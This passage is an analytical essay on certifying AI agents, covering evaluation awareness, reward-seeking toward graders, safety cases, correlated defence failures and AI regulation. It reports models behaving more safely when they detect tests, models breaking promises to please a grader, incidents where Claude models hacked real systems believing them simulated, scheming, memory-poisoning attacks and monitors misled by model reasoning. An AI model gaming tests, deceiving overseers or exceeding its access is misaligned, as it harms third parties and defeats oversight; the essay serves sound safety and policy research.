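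Suppose testers want to know whether such an agent would escape human control. If they give it a real opportunity to escape, the test may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If they stage a false one, the agent recognises it and behaves well, so they learn nothing from a pass. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Michael Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, centres its argument on this problem. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

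In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained the second premise through an earlier paper written with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. A reinforcement learner learns what counts as success from rewards that reach it by some physical route. If it forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, it will hypothesize that controlling this route would bring high reward. If it gives up little by experimenting, a rational agent will test that hypothesis. Once it controls its own reward, the remaining threat to that reward is that somebody might interrupt it, and it can always reduce that risk a little more by using more resources.

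Cohen doesn't extend this to every possible agent. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and Cohen could not say what in human development leads them to refuse. Benign long-term planners may also be possible, though nobody knows how to make one. At the time of the interview, Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that got their strength from imitating human text. AI companies have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, which makes the premise more relevant but doesn't prove it.

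The fourth premise is the easiest to test, and present models are imperfect at telling tests from real use. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that this imperfection can be enough to make testing work. In its mathematical model, a developer hides from a possibly misaligned AI whether a task is real or one of many tests. With enough tests, the developer can either catch the misaligned AI or leave it with no better option than to behave well in deployment. The tests can still catch it even if it has partial information about which tasks are real.

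Suppose an agent steals whenever a situation looks real to it, and 1% of tests do. Its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if only one test in a billion looks real, the agent will almost certainly pass all 1,000.

Cohen answers that tricking the agent will eventually stop working. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers in which staged tests work on the best agents of the day, and none of them would apply to the first agent that sees through the staging. That is a good argument against extrapolating from today's agents to much more capable ones. It also implies that the tests are informative until such an agent exists, so the dilemma depends on how often a model mistakes a test for real deployment, which people can try to measure. However, a model that can hide its intentions might also hide how often it recognises a test.

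The third premise fails for the narrow invoice agent. The company can give it the chance to pay one real euro into what looks like a stranger's account but belongs to the tester. This is real use, and a failure costs a euro. The method stops working if the agent behaves well with small sums and badly with large ones, or if nobody can keep the possible harm small, as with an agent that might take over the systems it runs on.

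### How well current models recognise tests

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could detect tests better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

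Recognition at this level can distort a test only by a limited amount. Suppose the model's ratings of tests and of real prompts follow two normal distributions of equal width, and it fails only on prompts it judges to be real. At the cut-off that best separates the two groups, it judges 34% of tests and 66% of real prompts to be real, so the failure rate in tests is about half the true rate. At a more cautious cut-off, it judges 1% of tests and about 6% of real prompts to be real, so the failure rate in tests is about a sixth of the true rate. A certifier could allow for an error of that size by running more tests.

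Frontier models are probably better at recognising tests. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have found that frontier models can distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability. Larger models also seem to be more aware of evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, examined the internal activity of 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. However, according to The Decoder, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models overestimate how often they are being tested.

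A model's ability to recognise tests affects a certificate only if it changes the model's behaviour, which it sometimes does. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that behaved more safely when it recognised a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment that removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned evaluation, after which its covert behaviour increased. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that strengthening or weakening the internal signal of test awareness significantly changed how safely models behaved, though the effect differed between models.

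Some of the effects make the model look less safe. Nayan and colleagues found that presenting a request as hypothetical cut outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. In 140 comparisons on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 21 changes of framing had a significant effect, and the largest raised compliance by 30 points. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), compliance is associated in particular with the model reasoning that somebody is measuring its capabilities. If a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, gave only a single rate of evaluation awareness, a certifier could not tell from it whether the safety results were too good or too bad.

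A model may also learn about tests from its training data. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Descriptions of well-known benchmarks are easy to find online, so ordinary training data could have a similar but milder effect, raising a model's safety scores without changing how it behaves with real users.

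### Models that side with their grader

A model can also get perfect test results without detecting any particular test. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's outputs which it has learned.

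Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what the model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that forced it to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

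The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the grader's described preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

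Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that the user would have preferred. Models' written reasoning was also an incomplete guide to their behaviour. On tests designed to bring out behaviour that favours the grader, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted in its favour in 39–42%, so in at least 7% they sided with the grader without mentioning it.

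These rates do not carry over to models that have had safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But the method gives a certifier a way around Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because it compares what a system does under two different beliefs instead of only collecting more test results. The certifier needs enough access to fine-tune the model, can find only a dependence that somebody thought to look for, and must assume that the original model would respond as the altered copies do.

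### When a model takes the real world for a test

If a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, the danger comes from real situations that look like tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of this general kind between July and September 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth and examined the causes. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute differed in an important way because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

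In all four disclosed incidents, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice target and find a secret piece of text. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
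- An internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

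In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% of them as signs of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, over the period when it was weighing up whether the internet was real.

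Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of runs either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. This means f_R is low only if "real" means that the model has been told so outright, which rarely happens in deployment.

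Anthropic's tests before release also predicted little of what happened in these incidents. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task has a legitimate obstacle. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, by an amount within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. None of its tests had given the model a task with no permitted solution in a setting with mixed signs of simulation and reality.

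The company then built such a test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only in runs where they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test did not measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this error, since many training environments are simulations and an unsure model may lean towards assuming it is in one.

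This is a developer's account of its own models, though Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate the incidents. The company also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Nearly all those transcripts came from settings where the model could not reach real systems, so the search provides little evidence about how often such behaviour occurs when models can.

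### What evidence from inside the model adds

Certifiers have good reason to examine a system's internal activity. If an agent behaves differently when a sign of testing is present, its internal activity must register that sign during the tests. Two systems with identical test records can therefore differ in how they produce them. Santos-Grueiro concludes that certifiers need records of internal activity as well as inputs and outputs, but does not claim that current tools can read the internal records well enough for a guarantee. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also recommends using internal evidence to support black-box audits.

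A model that represents the difference between tests and real use may still be harmless. Many models represent this difference, just as they represent the difference between French and Spanish, and many may do nothing with it. To find out whether the representation matters, researchers can strengthen or suppress it and see whether behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the representation affects behaviour, but finding no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the researchers may have suppressed only one of several signals.

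Anthropic's investigation illustrates fairly well what the tools can now do. One tool turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of text. It found a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, although the model's own text expressed no such doubt. Another tool found representations of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. Both results suggest that the model was less sure than its text indicated. But the first tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the findings as inconclusive on their own.

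Certifying a model with such a tool would require knowing how often the tool misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. If, hypothetically, 5% of candidate models had a hidden switch, and a detector flagged 90% of those and 10% of the rest, a clean result would lower the chance that a model has the switch from 5% to about 0.6%. That is still thousands of times higher than a failure probability of one in a million. Real detectors have no established error rates for misaligned frontier models, because researchers seldom know whether a given model is misaligned. Some planted behaviours are also provably hard to detect.

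Internal evidence is becoming more necessary because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2 and notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's claims about a simulation and flagged only about 1% of its actions.

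Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its effort from explaining whole networks to building tools that can help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on some of these tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A certifier could reasonably refuse a certificate because the tools detect a problem, but should not grant one because they detect none. The invoice agent's payment check does not depend on these tools, since it works the same way whether or not the agent takes the invoice to be a test.

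## Certificates for declared conditions and how they are renewed

Safety engineers certify aircraft, reactors and cars only for declared conditions of use. They set a tolerable failure rate, argue from evidence that the machine will not exceed it, watch for departures from the declared conditions, and reassess after changes. In the terms of the opening section, such a certificate bounds the failure rate over a distribution D that covers only the declared conditions.

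### Declared limits in the air and on the road

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it then needs somewhere to land. US rules normally keep such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airlines fly farther away, for example up to 180 minutes, if that combination of aircraft and engine is reliable enough. The limit for 180 minutes is one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours across the world's fleet, and the limit for longer distances is half that rate. Manufacturers must report the fleet's reliability to the FAA, investigate shutdowns that their designs caused, and tell airlines what to fix to keep the rate below the limit.

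The risk depends on both the distance and the failure rate. Suppose one engine stops three hours from the nearest airport. If the other fails once in 50,000 hours, it has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping before the aircraft lands. A less reliable engine would carry the same risk on a shorter diversion.

Makers of self-driving cars declare an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a lane, at first allowed self-driving only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. German regulators approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under those limits in December 2021. When such a car is about to leave its declared conditions, it signals the driver to take over, and it slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond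 for at least ten seconds. Mercedes needed a new approval to raise the speed to 95 km/h, which it received three years after the first.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the same approach to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. For an AI system, the envelope includes the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools, and the attacks it should withstand.

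It is harder to tell when an AI system has left its declared conditions than when a car has. A car can measure its speed, and the invoice agent's harness can compare the model version and tools with those on the certificate. But the harness can only estimate whether this month's invoices resemble last month's, and a thief will try to make a fraudulent invoice look ordinary.

A map of the conditions at least shows which ones nobody has tested. On The Foretellix CTO Blog, an engineer who spent decades verifying computer chips and driverless cars recommends dividing the conditions into "buckets". For a car, a bucket might combine a manoeuvre, a level of traffic and a type of weather. For an AI model, it might combine a kind of request, the person making it and the expected reaction. Suppose the invoice agent handles five invoice formats, takes instructions from four sources, and uses a supplier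 database that may be online, slow or offline. That makes 60 buckets. If the tests cover 45 of them, the certificate should exclude the other 15 or list them as untested risks. The map can't include a dimension nobody thought of, but it does show which buckets are empty, even when the total number of tests is large.

### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram that runs from a top claim down through sub-claims to evidence.

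For the invoice agent, the declared conditions might be one version of the model, two tools, no memory between invoices, and electronic invoices for at most €10,000 from 400 suppliers on file. The top claim is that the agent has at most a 1% probability of paying an account that belongs to none of the suppliers over the next 12 months. The percentages in the table are invented judgements of how likely each sub-claim is to be false.

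| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through a check that blocks accounts not on the list | A machine-checked proof of the code, and a review of the bank's permissions | The proof covers the version that is running | 0.5% |
| The list starts with genuine accounts only | Staff phoned all 400 suppliers | The phone numbers were genuine | 1% |
| Thieves can make at most 50 requests to change the list | The harness freezes the list after 50 requests of any kind | Nobody can reset the counter | 0.1% |
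| Staff approve at most 1 fraudulent request in 10,000 | They follow a written procedure and refused all 300 fake requests | Real thieves are no more convincing than the fake requests | 10% |
| The conditions stay as declared | The harness compares the model, tools and permissions with the certificate every day | The comparison covers every change that matters | 1% |

If all five sub-claims are true, the earlier proof applies and the chance of a wrong payment is at most 0.5%, within the limit. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is

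0.995 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 87.7%.

This probability is between 87.4% (100% minus the sum of the doubts) and 90%, however the doubts are related. Removing every doubt except the one about staff could be very expensive for the company and would add less than three percentage points. Halving the doubt about staff would raise the product to 92.6%. If a sub-claim were false, the top claim might still be true, but the safety case would no longer be a reason to believe it.

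Putting the remaining doubt at only 10% is also optimistic. An assessor who started with a flat prior on the approval rate would be only 3% confident, after 300 refusals, that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The other 87 percentage points needed to reach 90% confidence have to come from the written procedure and from experience at similar companies, so the case should include reasons for giving those so much weight.

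The company's chance of paying a thief can also be higher than the 1% in the top claim. If staff approve 1 fraudulent request in 100, the chance of a wrong payment is almost 40%, as in the earlier example. A 10% chance that staff are this error-prone adds about four percentage points by itself, four times the stated limit. A certificate that gave the 1% without the doubts about it would mislead the people who rely on it.

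### What alignment safety cases leave out

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. Most published examples are outlines, such as one arguing that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think researchers in this area use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method.

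Their main complaint is that these cases begin too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing bad enough to prevent release. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but they base much of their argument on decisions made during design. In an equivalent case for an AI model, the developer would explain what it removed from the training data, which training methods it rejected, and how it weighed the risk of a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. It would also have to defend in advance decisions like Anthropic's choice to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in giving up.

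Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no reasoning connecting the two. A model that fails a set of hacking tasks is safe only if, among other things, the testers brought out its full ability and attackers won't have better tools. A reviewer would want to question those assumptions.

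Safety engineers also keep a log of hazards and name a person who accepts whatever risk remains. UK regulation generally requires them to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. Under the engineers' approach, a named person would have to accept the risk from the remaining scheming and explain why reducing it further was not worthwhile.

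The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout development. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that writes its own case still has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the conclusion is favourable. An independent reviewer who could reject the case would help more than a better template for writing it.

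The top goal in their worked example is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophe in its operating context. The example divides this goal into controls on deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, and controls on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each group includes measures for development, deployment and the period after deployment. The results in the diagram are placeholders such as "X%", so the example shows how to organise the argument without establishing that anyone has strong enough evidence to complete it. Nobody can yet defensibly quantify the uncertainty about deceptive alignment.

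### When several defences fail together

The company could depend less on its staff by having the bank also approve each change to the list. If staff and the bank each approve 1 fraudulent request in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1 in 10,000, which is the rate the safety case requires. If staff and the bank each refuse all of 300 fraudulent requests, that is enough to support each 1-in-100 rate with 95% confidence.

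The two failure rates can't simply be multiplied if one cause can defeat both layers. Suppose the bank checks a request by phoning the number in the company's own records. A thief who has changed that number will fool both the bank and the staff, and the joint failure rate could again be close to 1 in 100. Testing the joint rate directly would take 30,000 fake requests, as many as the company originally needed. Adding a layer therefore saves testing only if somebody can argue from the design that the layers fail for different reasons.

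With three layers that each fail 1% of the time, independence would make all three fail together once in a million cases. Let β be the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats all three. The probability that all three fail is then about

0.01β + (0.01 × (1 − β))³.

If β is only 1%, the result is about 0.01%, a hundred times worse than if the layers failed independently. If β is 90%, the result is 0.9%, and the second and third layers add almost no protection.

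The aviation industry learned this from a near-accident in 1983, when an Eastern Air Lines jet lost power from all three engines near Miami because mechanics had fitted the same part to each engine without its oil seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed. US rules for long-distance flights by twin-engine aircraft now require airlines to avoid doing the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they can't, a different mechanic must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must supervise.

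Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared causes among seven alignment techniques. They asked whether each technique would be at risk under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or collusion between AI systems. Three techniques that fit easily into current training have almost the same weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers
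- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model rates them against written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable model supervises a more capable one.

All three techniques are vulnerable to extreme or sudden gains in capability, and to a model that learns to deceive early in training. They can also fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, or if the model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way. The fifth shared weakness is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Because of these shared weaknesses, a developer who used all three techniques could not reasonably multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that all three would fail.

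Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation, clearly threatens both techniques. It also threatens every other technique they considered except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. They expect Scientist AI to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

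Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They judged each combination by reasoning rather than by experiment, and they are inconsistent about iterated amplification. In their table it has no problems with deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. A certifier can't get a value for β from their study, but can use it to identify which claims of independence to distrust. Experiments support the general worry. Pan and colleagues cite work in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A company that wants a second opinion on its invoice agent's decisions should therefore look for a reviewer that doesn't share the agent's model, data or view of the invoice.

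### What ends a certificate's validity

Evidence about a system applies to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow, and to retest whatever the change affects. The invoice agent's safety case shows why different changes undermine different evidence.

| Change | Example | Evidence that no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
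| Weights | The developer updates the model | Tests of the model's behaviour and proofs about its weights |
| Tools | The agent gets a web browser | The argument that it has no other route to the money |
| Memory | The agent starts keeping notes on suppliers | Tests in which it handled each invoice afresh |
| Users | A newly acquired firm sends scanned invoices | The failure rate measured on electronic invoices |
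| Capabilities | A new model can find flaws in the harness | The assumption that the model cannot tamper with the check |

The proof of the payment check still holds when the model's weights change, as long as the new model can't tamper with the check. A company that relies on the model's good behaviour has to redo its safety argument for each new version. Developers now replace models every few months, so it makes sense to base as much of the argument as possible on parts of the system that change less often.

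The agent's memory is hard to certify because it changes with every invoice. Pan and colleagues cite attacks that plant text in an agent's memory through ordinary queries and steer its later actions. The company can wipe the memory after each invoice or test the agent with memories that a hostile supplier has had months to fill. If the agent can also alter its own code or weights, the harness should block each change until the new version passes the required checks.

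Some certificates are meant to cover successor models in advance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one example. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. The developer then doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment for a minor update. But someone has to decide whether a new model is within the scope, and a developer with a release date to meet is not well placed to make that decision.

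Reassessment should go to whoever can see the relevant change. The invoice company sees new tools, users and permissions, so it should suspend the certificate when the harness detects an unapproved change. The model's developer should retest each new set of weights before anyone deploys it. An independent assessor should review the case before first use, after any change that undermines a sub-claim, and on a fixed date. The fixed date matters because some assumptions fail without any change to the system. For example, if thieves get software that imitates suppliers' voices, the evidence about staff is out of date.

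Frontier models need their first assessment before public release, because developers use them internally before selling them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered this internal use in a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its findings applied to a one-month window. That limit is sensible, but it means outsiders would need to repeat the work often.

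### Risk reports and a cancelled release

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest thing to a published safety case for a frontier model. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight undetected. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic's finding of little severe misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence if a model could hide its misbehaviour. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation, and also says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

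The report expresses its doubts in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", so a reader can't calculate how they combine. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Such a rating is in effect a bound on the failure rate without a number, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred or one in a million.

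Anthropic's risk report covered models up to 15 July and appeared a month later. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review but had not done so. METR did review two parts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Reviewers with this level of access can find gaps in an argument, but they have to trust the underlying test results.

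METR had much more access for its November review, which concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the equivalent section in February. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

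The disagreement in November was over a small difference. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the rate of improvement at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody can tell from such data whether the true figure is above or below two. Reassessment should therefore begin as soon as the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold, rather than when the best estimate does.

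Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing the methods could increase the risk being assessed. But a certificate needs evidence that others can check, and here the public has to rely on one evaluator's judgement.

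In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised task and on a test of honestly reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

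This decision was based on a test record, which is much better evidence for refusing a model than for approving one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Anyone who reads its test results should also want to know how many earlier candidates failed, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

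### What laws require, and what three US bills would add

The EU AI Act of 2024 follows the older approach of product safety law. It requires a conformity assessment before sale for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security for its stated purpose. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the result is what ISO calls a declaration rather than a certification.

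The Act handles change fairly well. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Certificates issued by an outside body expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. That is a long time for software whose developer may replace the model every few months.

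A conformity assessment usually consists of a test record with a declared purpose, plus evidence that the provider followed certain procedures. It becomes a failure-rate bound only if the provider measures accuracy on a fair sample of real use. The invoice agent would probably not need a conformity assessment, because paying suppliers is not among the Act's high-risk uses. The general-purpose model inside it wouldn't need one either. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before release.

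By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations would produce a test record, and the government could block a model that did badly, much as OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer would not have to prove any particular level of safety first.

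Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The value of an approval would depend on the evidence behind it. If the regulator relied on a fixed set of evaluations, an approval would be an official record of the results. To get a bound on the failure rate, the regulator would have to define the failure, sample from realistic use and state a tolerable rate. It could demand a limited guarantee for parts such as a payment check, but nobody could supply one for a whole frontier model.

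The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could in principle see models the company uses but hasn't released, along with evidence too sensitive to publish. That would address two weaknesses of the METR reviews, although the evaluators would still collect test records and rough estimates of risk. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would give assessors more time between models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for developers to replace their current models several times.

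The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability determines who pays when a model does something its certificate did not cover, and it doesn't require anyone to make any of the four claims about the model.

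## Choosing between preventing failures and recovering from them

Any certificate a company could realistically get for an AI agent allows some failures, so the company also has to decide what to do after one. It can spend money on prevention, which makes failures less likely, or on recovery, which means detecting a failure, limiting its harm and restoring a safe state. The better choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the harm in time. People who agree that nobody can certify strong alignment but want opposite policies for AI also disagree about whether harm can be undone in time.

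### What prevention and recovery are each worth

Let p be the failure probability and r the chance of timely recovery after a failure. A failure costs D if nobody recovers in time and d if somebody does. The expected loss per use is

L = p × [(1 − r)D + r·d].

The part in square brackets is the average loss per failure. Differentiating L gives the value of a small improvement in each factor:

- lowering p saves (1 − r)D + r·d per unit of p
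- raising r saves p(D − d) per unit of r.

The better a company is at preventing failures, the less it gains from improving recovery, and vice versa. For example, a company that recovers almost all its stolen money gains little from having fewer thefts. When d is tiny compared with D, the loss is close to p(1 − r)D. Halving the failure rate then saves as much as halving the share of failures the company doesn't recover from, so it should do whichever costs less.

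The cost includes the cost of evidence. Suppose the invoice agent has passed 30,000 tests without a failure, so p could be as high as about 1 in 10,000, and 10 million uses could bring about 1,000 wrong payments. Let each one cost €1,000 if the money is gone and €1 if the bank gets it back automatically. Without recovery, the expected loss is up to €1,000,000. With r = 0.99, it is

1,000 × (0.01 × €1,000 + 0.99 × €1) = €10,990.

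To support the same figure by prevention alone, the company would have to show that p is at most 1.1 in a million, which would take about 2.7 million clean tests. Once recovery works this well, further prevention is worth much less. Halving p now saves about €5,500, down from €500,000.

The company also needs evidence that r is 0.99. It can get this without waiting for rare failures by sending payments to a tester's account and checking whether its staff and the bank recover the money in time. By the 3/n bound, 300 such drills without a miss would support r ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. So 30,000 tests and 300 drills can replace 2.7 million tests, although the confidence that both bounds hold may be only 90%.

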